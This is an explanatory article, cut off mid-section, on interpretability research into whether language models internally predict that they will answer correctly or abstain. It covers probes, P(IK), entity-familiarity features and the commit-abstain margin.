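# When a language model decides whether it knows the answer

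## How a model produces an answer and what deciding could mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question one small piece of text at a time. If its training never supplied the fact, it may still give a fluent, specific and false answer, which researchers call a hallucination, or it may write "I don't know". The point at which the model settles on one of these replies has practical consequences. If it does so before its first word, a developer could in principle detect the outcome from the network's internals and intervene before anyone sees a false claim. If the information needed to decide forms only after the model has written an answer, training it to decline at the outset would require a judgment it cannot yet make.

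The question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is enough to show the whole process. It comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. An engineering institute gives the award for work on neural networks, fuzzy systems and related kinds of computing. Michio Sugeno received it in 2010. John Hopfield received it in 2009, which makes him a tempting wrong answer.

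### From tokens to an answer

Models handle text as tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. One model might cut "Michio Sugeno" into four of them: "Mich", "io", "Sug" and "eno". For any stretch of text, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, in which each factor depends on everything before it:

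P(Michio Sugeno | question) = P(Mich | question) × P(io | question, Mich) × P(Sug | question, Michio) × P(eno | question, Michio Sug)

If the four factors are 0.60, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99, their product is about 0.52. Most of the uncertainty comes from the first factor, since the remaining tokens are very likely once the model has produced "Mich". Researchers usually add the logarithms of such factors instead of multiplying them, so a confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens is called log-probability confidence.

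Inside the network, each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum to which every layer adds something. Write h(l, i) for the vector at layer l and position i. This vector is the hidden state. Leaving aside some rescaling, layer l does two things:

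mid(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + Attention[h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, i)]

h(l, i) = mid(l, i) + FeedForward[mid(l, i)]

The attention step brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward step works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A token whose raw score is 3 points higher than another's is about twenty times as probable.

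The list inside the attention bracket stops at i, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden state over the word "Rosenblatt" contains no information about "2010", because the year comes later in the question. The whole question first becomes available at the last token of the prompt, before any of the answer exists.

A model also reads its prompt differently from how it writes its answer. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes prefill, in which the model processes the prompt's tokens together, from decode, in which it produces one token per step. In both phases, the attention layers store two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which the model looks up when processing later tokens instead of recomputing them. What the network computed while reading the question therefore remains stored while it writes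 the answer. Later tokens can't change those stored vectors, but the model may use them heavily or hardly at all when producing those tokens.

### Depth and position

Every hidden state has a layer and a position, and "when" can refer to either. A model with 32 layers that reads a 15-token prompt and writes a 4-token answer passes through 19 × 32 = 608 hidden states. While it reads, it processes all the prompt tokens together, layer by layer, so the layer is the only useful measure of time. While it writes, each token must pass through all 32 layers before the next one can start, so position becomes the main measure of time and the layer marks smaller steps within each position.

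A prediction can form well before the last layer. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) looks for this by taking the hidden state from a middle layer, treating it as the last layer's output, and seeing which tokens it favours. It also notes earlier observations that the final layers often change the hidden state very little, which would mean the model effectively chooses a token some way before the last layer.

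According to the first equation above, attention in layer 26 reads the output of layer 25, so information that first forms at layer 25 of one position can reach later positions only from layer 26 upwards. The lower layers at the next position get none of it except through the token the model has just written, which enters at the bottom of the network. A result from high in the network can therefore go through all the layers again only if the model writes it down. This is part of why a chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before a final answer, can change that answer.

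Five kinds of position come up again and again in research on this subject.

| Position | In the example | What its hidden state can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The colon in "Answer:", or a marker that opens the model's turn | The whole question, none of the reply |
| Points within a chain of thought | The end of each sentence of reasoning | The question and the reasoning so far |
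| First answer token | "Mich" | Everything before it, plus the start of the name |
| Last answer token | "eno" | Everything before it, plus the whole name |
| Post-answer token | The line break after the name | The question and the finished answer |

This table is easy to misread by one position, because each hidden state produces the next token. The hidden state at the last prompt token produces "Mich", and the hidden state over "Mich" produces "io". The word "first" can also mislead, because the first token of a reply may not be the first token of the answer. A reply that opens with "The 2010 award went to" has several tokens before the name, and a reasoning model may write hundreds. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, address this by defining exact answer tokens, the ones whose alteration would change whether the answer is right. In "The 2010 award went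 to Michio Sugeno", only the tokens of "Michio Sugeno" would be exact answer tokens.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) singles out the line break because it comes directly after the answer and has no content of its own. The last answer token is part of the answer, so its hidden state mixes the answer's content with any assessment of it. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point. If a user asks "how sure are you?" on the next line, the hidden state at the line break cannot reflect that request, so any confidence found there formed without prompting. Researchers can also study these states after the model has finished, because pasting the answer back into the prompt reproduces the states that arose when the model first wrote it.

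### Reading and changing a hidden state

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from hidden states. To build one for correctness, run the model on a few thousand questions, save the hidden state at one layer of the last prompt token, and mark each answer right or wrong. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use about the simplest recipe there is. They average the hidden states that led to right answers, average those that led to wrong ones, and take the difference w between the two averages as a direction. A new hidden state h gets the score

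score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two will do for an example. Let the average for right answers be (4, 3) and the average for wrong ones (1, −1). Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and μ is (2.5, 1). If the award question produces the hidden state (1.5, 0), its score is (−3 − 4) / 5 = −1.4, on the side of the wrong answers.

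A good probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues raise this caution about probes in general.

Researchers use steering to test whether a model uses the information a probe reads. They add a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs and watch whether its behaviour changes. Shrinking the direction from the example to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and adding three times that to (1.5, 0) gives (3.3, 2.4). The probe's score rises from −1.4 to +1.6. Arithmetic guarantees this rise, so the test is what the remaining layers do with the altered vector. If the model declined to answer 40 questions out of 100 before the change and 25 after it, the direction has some influence on whether the model answers. If the count stays at 40, the probe may have been reading something that the rest of the network does not use, or the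 added vector may have been too small.

Two measures describe how good a confidence score or a probe is, and they can give very different results. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two right answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all four would leave the AUROC unchanged.

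A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), then gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 16 right (40%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. If the model instead reported 64% confidence on every question, its calibration would be perfect, because 64 of the 100 answers are right. But its AUROC would drop to 0.5, and its confidence would no longer help identify which answers to doubt.

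### Five things that "decides it knows" can mean

Abstention means declining to give an answer because the model does not know it or because the question has none. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treat them separately. The narrower usage suits questions about knowledge better, since a model can refuse to explain how to make a poison even when it has all the details. Even under the narrower usage, some replies are hard to classify. For example, "I can't say for certain, but I believe it was John Hopfield" starts like an abstention but then gives a wrong answer. The grading rules of Wei and colleagues count this reply as incorrect despite the hedge, and count a plain "I don't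 know" as not attempted.

With that in place, "the model decides whether it knows" turns out to cover at least five different claims.

In the weakest sense of deciding, the hidden states contain a correctness signal, which is information that someone with a probe can use to predict whether the answer will be right, or to tell whether a finished answer is right. At the last prompt token, the signal can only be a forecast. If the program picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same prompt can yield Sugeno on one run and Hopfield on the next from an identical hidden state, so no reading at that token can tell the two runs apart. A reading at the post-answer token can, because the text then includes one of the names.

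Another claim is that the model favours answering over abstaining. This means that, at the last prompt token, the best token for starting an answer scores higher than the best token for starting an "I don't know". Nguyen and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the commit-abstain margin. A model can favour answering without having the fact, and it may do so on nearly every question if its training rewarded guesses more often than admissions of ignorance.

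A stronger claim is that the model has a confidence that affects its behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process in which the model internally estimates how likely its answer is to be correct, then compares that estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.5, the model abstains. If an experimenter raises the estimate to 0.6 without changing the question, the model should answer. If changing the estimate doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model has at most a correctness signal, however accurate.

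"Deciding" may also mean commitment, the point after which further generation doesn't change the model's answer or its choice to answer at all. One can look for this point in a chain of thought by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and forcing an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) sort the results into three stages, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of it. Suppose those confidences are 0.10 and 0.90, so the threshold is 0.50. After a sentence about what the award is for, no name gets above 0.50, so the model is at the no-guess stage. After a sentence about neural networks, Hopfield reaches 0.60, which is a mid-guess. After the model writes that Hopfield's year was 2009, Sugeno reaches 0.90 and stays there through every later sentence, which makes it the final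 guess. If the model had stayed with Hopfield, it would have been just as committed to a wrong answer.

Finally, the model may state that it knows. When asked how sure it is, it might write "90%" or "almost certain", which is called verbal confidence. It produces those words the same way it produces any others, and experiments are needed to show whether they track anything inside the network. The model may also write, unprompted, that the answer it just gave is wrong, as in "John Hopfield. Actually, that is wrong, he received it in 2009." This is called a retraction, and it shows that a model can commit to writing a name without a settled view that the name is right.

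These claims can lead to opposite conclusions even at a single position. Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the probe from the earlier example returns −1.4 at the colon, a score that usually precedes a wrong answer from this model. At the same position, the final layer gives "John" a raw score of 14 and the best abstaining token 11, which makes "John" about twenty times as probable, and the reply becomes "John Hopfield". Nothing happened between the two readings that could explain the mismatch. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) makes its comparisons this way, reading a probe and the model's own output layer at the same position in the same pass. Anyone who takes deciding to mean a readable forecast would conclude that the model had registered its likely error before it wrote a word, but on the view that deciding is a preference for answering, the model had decided it knew.

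## Predicting whether the answer will be right before it is written

How well a probe can predict from the last prompt token whether a model will answer correctly depends heavily on the kind of question. Its predictions clearly beat guessing on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia is almost useless on multi-step maths problems. Researchers also disagree about whether these predictions reflect what a particular model knows or only that some questions are hard for every model.

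### P(IK) and P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguished two judgments. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone.

For the award question, a researcher would sample an answer from the model, such as "John Hopfield", and put it in a new prompt as a proposed answer with the options (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). The method needs no extra training, but without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were near 50%. On short-answer tasks, the scores improved when the prompt listed five of the model's own samples before asking about one of them. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from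 wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

P(IK) has to be trained. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the target. If 20 of the 30 correctly named Sugeno, the training data would contain the award question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the ideal output would be 0.67. They added a small output layer to the model, read it at the question's final token, and trained the whole network along with it. Unlike an ordinary probe, this training changes the network itself, so it could have created part of the signal.

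The target can overstate what a model knows when the answer is easy to guess. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A random pick is right about 75% of the time, so a model that doesn't know what "composite" means would still get a P(IK) of about 0.75.

Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen trivia after training on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. It scored 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, and 0.606 on completing stories. Training on all of these tasks except GSM8K raised the story score to 0.853 and the GSM8K score to 0.752. Calibration transferred worse than ranking did. On the stories, for example, the trivia-trained model predicted a low chance of success for nearly everything.

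P(IK) also depended on the rest of the prompt. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" the score was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles. On word problems, partial solutions raised the score and hints from unrelated problems lowered it. So the model can't be basing P(IK) only on a memory of which topics are obscure.

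### A direction at the last prompt token

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for a similar forecast in six open models without changing their weights. Their probe is the difference-of-means score from the previous section. They gave each model three example questions and then had it answer at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token, so each question had only one possible reply.

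They computed the direction from TriviaQA alone, then applied it unchanged to GSM8K and to questions about which country a city is in, the birth years of notable people, the winners of Olympic events, and simple sums such as 5 plus 2. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

| Model | Trivia | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
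| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

For most models, the direction worked better on cities than on the trivia it came from. It also usually worked better than asking the model for its confidence as a percentage, which gave AUROCs between 0.502 and 0.643 on trivia. One exception is Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.913.

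The method fails on the word problems in GSM8K. Arithmetic itself is not the obstacle, since the trivia direction transferred well to simple sums. A classifier built on a new direction, computed from GSM8K itself, had an accuracy of 65% to 67%, against about 50% for one built on the trivia direction. Most likely, the hidden states do contain a forecast for these problems, but it lies along a different direction. Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some of them track features specific to one kind of question.

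A direction learned from one kind of question may rank another kind well by likely correctness but still need a different cut-off between "will be right" and "will be wrong". On questions about cities, the direction learned from trivia gave a respectable AUROC of 0.840 for Ministral 8B, but a classifier using the trivia cut-off was only 50% accurate. Accuracy rose to 77% when both the direction and the cut-off came from city questions. Anyone using such a probe on a new kind of question would need some labelled examples of that kind to set the cut-off.

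The probe did poorly in early layers, and its performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of 32 for Mistral 7B, but 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. A direction trained on 160 trivia questions already worked well, and one trained on 2,560 matched the result from all 48,540.

Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know", although the prompt pressed them for an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong when they computed the direction. Even so, the questions that drew them scored lower than the questions that the models attempted and got wrong. In Mistral 7B, the lowest-scoring birth-year questions included one about a German royal named Victoria, which the model declined to answer. The highest-scoring right answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One confident error placed A. A. Milne's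 birth in 1892 instead of 1882. This pattern is consistent with the score measuring confidence, but it doesn't show that a low score makes the model abstain. An unfamiliar name could independently cause both the low score and the "I don't know", and the researchers did not test this by steering along the direction.

### Forecasting what the model will do

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, mostly used probes to predict which answer a model would give after writing out its reasoning, or whether it would abstain, rather than whether the answer would be correct. The labels come from the model's own output, so nobody needs to know the right answer. In the main experiments they used Llama 3.1 8B and read layer 18 of 32 at the final prompt token.

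Their probe may also defer. If it is not confident enough, the model simply generates its reply as usual. To set the threshold, Ashok and May took a separate set of validation questions and looked for the lowest value q at which

(predictions with confidence ≥ q that are right) / (all predictions with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

Suppose there are 1,000 validation questions. With the threshold q set to 0.7, the probe is confident about 600 of them and correct on 510 of those, or 85%, which is too low. With q set to 0.8, it is confident about 400 and correct on 364 of those, or 91%. At this higher threshold, the probe would handle about 40% of new questions and the model would handle the rest.

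The method borrows from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that attach error guarantees to predictions. I would treat the 90% as a target, although Ashok and May say their estimates carry such a guarantee. Standard conformal guarantees apply to all cases taken together, but this rule uses only the cases the probe accepts. In one of their tests, which predicted whether a model would follow a required output format, agreement on accepted cases fell to 84%.

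Across 27 text-classification datasets, a probe's prediction replaced the model's written reasoning whenever the probe was confident. This cut the cost of running the model by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points. Ashok and May tested whether a probe could predict abstention on two datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The probe was confident on just over 15% of the questions in KnownUnknown and 44% of those in SelfAware, and more than 90% of these confident predictions matched what the model then did. It was confident on 83% of a third dataset, but that dataset covers refusals of harmful requests.

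The abstention results have no text-only baseline, so the probe may partly detect the wording of unanswerable questions. The 90% figure is also less informative if the model rarely abstains, because always predicting that the model will answer would then be correct most of the time.

On CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, probes on the first quarter of the question's tokens did no better than chance. Agreement rose slowly over later tokens, then jumped at the final ones. Part of this is unavoidable because the answer options come late in the prompt. Forecasts were also somewhat worse when the model wrote more, although the correlation between output length and agreement was only about −0.06.

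### Why wrong multiple-choice answers were hard to predict

Ashok and May also trained probes to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, and these did little better than chance. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error when the model lacks the knowledge to identify it. But that would also rule out the result of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who predicted wrong trivia answers from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, at a similar depth. A model's activations can indicate that a name is unfamiliar even when the model lacks the fact needed to correct its answer.

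The format of the questions is a better candidate. Ashok and May cut every question down to two options, one right and one wrong, so a model that knows nothing is right half the time. Imagine a model that knows the answers to 50 questions out of 100 and guesses the rest. If the questions are open-ended, almost every guess is wrong, and a probe that perfectly identified the known questions would have an AUROC near 1. With two options, 25 of the guesses turn out right. There are then 75 right answers, of which 50 are known and 25 lucky, and the same perfect probe gets

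(50/75) × 1 + (25/75) × 0.5 = 0.83

Lucky guesses therefore weaken the forecast, but in this example it keeps most of its predictive power. The other difference is that the models in this experiment wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. The probe took its input from the end of the prompt, before any of that reasoning could change the answer.

Prediction can still work to some extent on multiple-choice questions. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on hidden states from six models answering MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and reported AUROCs from 0.576 to 0.740. However, the hidden states came from the first output token, by which point a model may already have chosen its option, and the classifiers could use non-linear patterns that a linear probe would miss. Guessing, combined with reasoning between the prediction and the answer,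 could plausibly explain the null result, but these experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it. Testing this would require varying the number of options and the presence of reasoning separately, on one model.

### Does the probe only measure difficulty?

Nearly every model finds it hard to give the birth year of a minor wrestler, so a probe could predict errors well just by recognising obscure names, without any information about what the particular model has learned. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection to their own work, and it applies to every result above.

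Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well classifiers could predict a language model's success from the text of the question alone. They converted each question into a vector with a separate OpenAI model, then trained classifiers on these vectors to predict which questions each language model would answer correctly. On trivia, boosted decision trees, a standard non-linear classifier, had AUROCs from 0.834 to 0.898 and beat the hidden-state direction for all six models. Outside trivia, the direction mostly did better. On cities, its AUROCs ranged from 0.732 to 0.880, compared with 0.663 to 0.710 for a simpler text classifier.

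The researchers conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that the text lacks. Their results support only the weaker claim that the direction transfers better than the text classifiers do. A general sense of how obscure a name is might also transfer well, and a language model could easily represent that. The text classifiers learned from each model's own record, so they could also pick up that one model is weak on opera and another on sport. Beating them therefore doesn't quite show self-knowledge.

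The evidence on code has a similar gap. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and the model's first attempt passed the tests on about 40% of them. A linear probe at the last prompt token predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.881. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco fitted a straight line from prompt length to each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state and subtracted the fitted part. The AUROC fell only to 0.842, while prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the linear effect of length is not the main explanation. But the tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and a probe that detected the tier could still score well. Di Cicco did not control for the tier or compare the probe with a classifier based on the task description.

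*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested the objection more thoroughly, on a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles with the answers True, False and Unknown. Kirin used a probe to predict whether the answer would be right from the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping only replies that had not stated an answer by then. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, against 0.515 for log-probability confidence over those tokens.

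Much of this information was also in the visible text. A classifier based on word and character patterns reached 0.641, and DeBERTa, a small language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same tokens, reached 0.770. But DeBERTa's result depended on which answer Kirin scored. Some replies give more than one final answer, and when Kirin scored the first instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523, while the probe reached 0.777.

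Kirin then generated 1,164 more puzzles to test difficulty directly. Log-probability confidence and simple facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the number of proof steps, gave an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states gave 0.683. Combining the hidden states with the simpler measures gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the simpler measures alone. The 95% interval for that gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may have added nothing.

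Comparing replies to the same puzzle rules out difficulty as an explanation. Kirin sampled several replies to each puzzle and paired a right one with a wrong one. The probe scored the right reply higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, but a text classifier did equally well (75%). Much of the probe's success may come from detecting which reply stated its answer sooner. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe did well when the wrong reply stated its answer first (76%) and no better than chance otherwise (52%). On GSM8K, the same test gave 53%, with an interval that included chance.

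This within-question test cannot work at the last prompt token, because every reply to a question starts from the same hidden state there. Kirin checked how much the final prompt state improved predictions based on simple facts about a puzzle. The gain was 0.026, and the interval again included zero. So in this model, most of the evidence that hidden states reflect more than difficulty comes from after the reasoning has begun.

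Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed the objection in *SCIURus* by training P(IK) probes on eight models and then damaging the models' processing in controlled ways. In one experiment they blanked out the name in a question such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", then restored the original hidden state at one place at a time. For that question, the right answer and the probe's confidence came back at almost the same places. Switching off whole components also tended to move accuracy and confidence together.

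This makes it less likely that the probe depends on a separate part of the network that only rates questions. It doesn't rule out the difficulty objection, though, because blanking out a name also removes the information that a measure of obscurity would need. The probe's confidence and the models' likelihood of answering correctly also sometimes moved in opposite directions. When the researchers asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the state over the word "Google" in the question made the models less likely to answer "Google" but raised the probe's confidence.

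The oldest and most direct test of whether P(IK) measures more than general difficulty comes from Kadavath and colleagues. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data, trained each to predict its own P(IK), and compared the predictions on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions that only it got right. Model A averaged 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on model B's, while model B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on model A's. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given the lower average to the same set of questions.

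Even this could arise if each model had merely learned from its training labels which topics it tends to get right. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Predictions of B's successes were better when training started from B (an AUROC of 0.872) than from A (0.846). For A's successes, the AUROC was 0.863 with either starting model. This suggests that a model has some knowledge specific to itself, but much less than the two models share. The comparison may understate the model-specific knowledge, because the models' training data overlapped and they got many of the same questions right. Comparing two models that had learned very different facts would be a stronger test.

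## How the model weighs answering against abstaining at the first token

A model's prediction that it will fail to answer correctly changes its reply only if the prediction makes an opening word such as "Unfortunately" more likely than the start of an answer. The best-studied influence on that choice is whether the model recognises the name in the question.

### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this recognition with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very long list. Many features respond to one identifiable thing.

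They asked Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If the model got at least two facts about an entity right, they labelled it known. If it got every fact wrong, they labelled it unknown, and they discarded the cases in between. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

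The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. In the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model, the scores peaked around layer 9. One feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Steering showed that these features can affect abstention. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the 2B chat model, it declined almost every question. When they strengthened the known-entity feature on a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, the model stopped declining and invented an answer. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so these results show the effect of a very strong intervention. A gentler test, in which the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, supports the same conclusion, as the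 model declined far less often. Effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect recall. Attention layers have many heads that each move information between positions in their own way, and some heads in later layers retrieve facts from the name. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the person. Low familiarity therefore makes the model both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve an answer.

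### A default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model out of interpretable features, mapped which features contributed to the next token, and tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

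One prompt was a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays. Given the prompt as plain text to continue, the model answered "Pickleball", but in a chat it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. The map for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format switches on. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. In this account, the chat model declines by default and answers only when something suppresses that default.

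For Michael Jordan, a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features inhibits the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words like "Underspecified".

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features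 strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. A model could make the same mistake on the question about the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award, because it may know the IEEE well and never have learned who won.

Some of the tests failed. Switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues report that their maps give satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present the successes as examples of mechanisms that exist and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are.

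Other models have the familiarity signal but rarely decline to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Simple measures of the concentration of network activity, taken before the answer began, separated famous names from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, the models declined twice and hedged once. Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy. The largest model answered correctly every time for only 19 of 42 famous athletes under strict grading, or 33 under lenient grading, and the same measures did not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

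A follow-up paper, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covers twelve models, of which only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer without intervention. Steering it one way along a familiarity direction at one layer raised its refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering it the other way cut its refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. Low familiarity doesn't lead to an "I don't know" in many models, so training probably determines whether it does.

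Attraction to famous names does not seem to explain why models hallucinate. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests this with questions that ask a model to choose between two scientists. The incorrect option was the more famous scientist in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those that the models got wrong. Familiarity with the subject of a question may encourage a model to answer, but it doesn't necessarily lead the model to pick the most familiar answer.

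### The commit-abstain margin

A model may abstain because of a name, but also because the question asks about the future or about something the supplied passage never mentions. Nguyen and colleagues studied the choice between answering and abstaining more generally, by measuring its outcome at the last prompt token and working backwards.

They listed 17 tokens that usually open an abstention, among them "Unfortunately", "Sorry", "Unclear", "Cannot" and "I". Every other token in the vocabulary counts as the start of an answer. In symbols, with c and a for the best answering and abstaining tokens and z for the raw score, the commit-abstain margin for a question x is

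Δ(x) = z(c) − z(a)

Because the final hidden state is a running sum, this difference splits into one contribution from each part of the network. Let o(k) be the output of component k, which is either an attention head or the feed-forward step of a layer (also called an MLP sublayer). Let u(c) and u(a) be the vectors that the final matrix uses to score the two tokens. Treating the last rescaling step as fixed,

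Δ(x) = κ(x) + v(1) + v(2) + … + v(K), where v(k) = [u(c) − u(a)] · o(k)

and κ(x) collects the small remaining terms. With two-number vectors, if u(c) − u(a) is (2, −1) and a head outputs (0.5, −1), the head contributes 1 + 1 = +2, a push towards answering. An output of (−1, 1) would contribute −3.

Nguyen and colleagues' main example is an unanswerable question put to Qwen 3.5 4B. Earlier layers built up a preference for answering, which late layers reduced but did not reverse. The best answering token ended with a logit 3.25 higher than the best abstaining token, which made it about 26 times as probable, and the model answered.

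In a second case, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The margin was +7.94, and the feed-forward step of layer 19 alone contributed +8.27. The largest negative contributions came from layers 21 and 27, at −2.29 and −2.73. The model replied that they could. The dataset marks this question as unanswerable because it is an open research problem. The reply is not far-fetched, though, so some of what the study counts as unsupported answering is milder than the word "hallucination" suggests.

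### How often the margin is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues computed the margin for ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems. SQuAD 2.0 pairs each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing.

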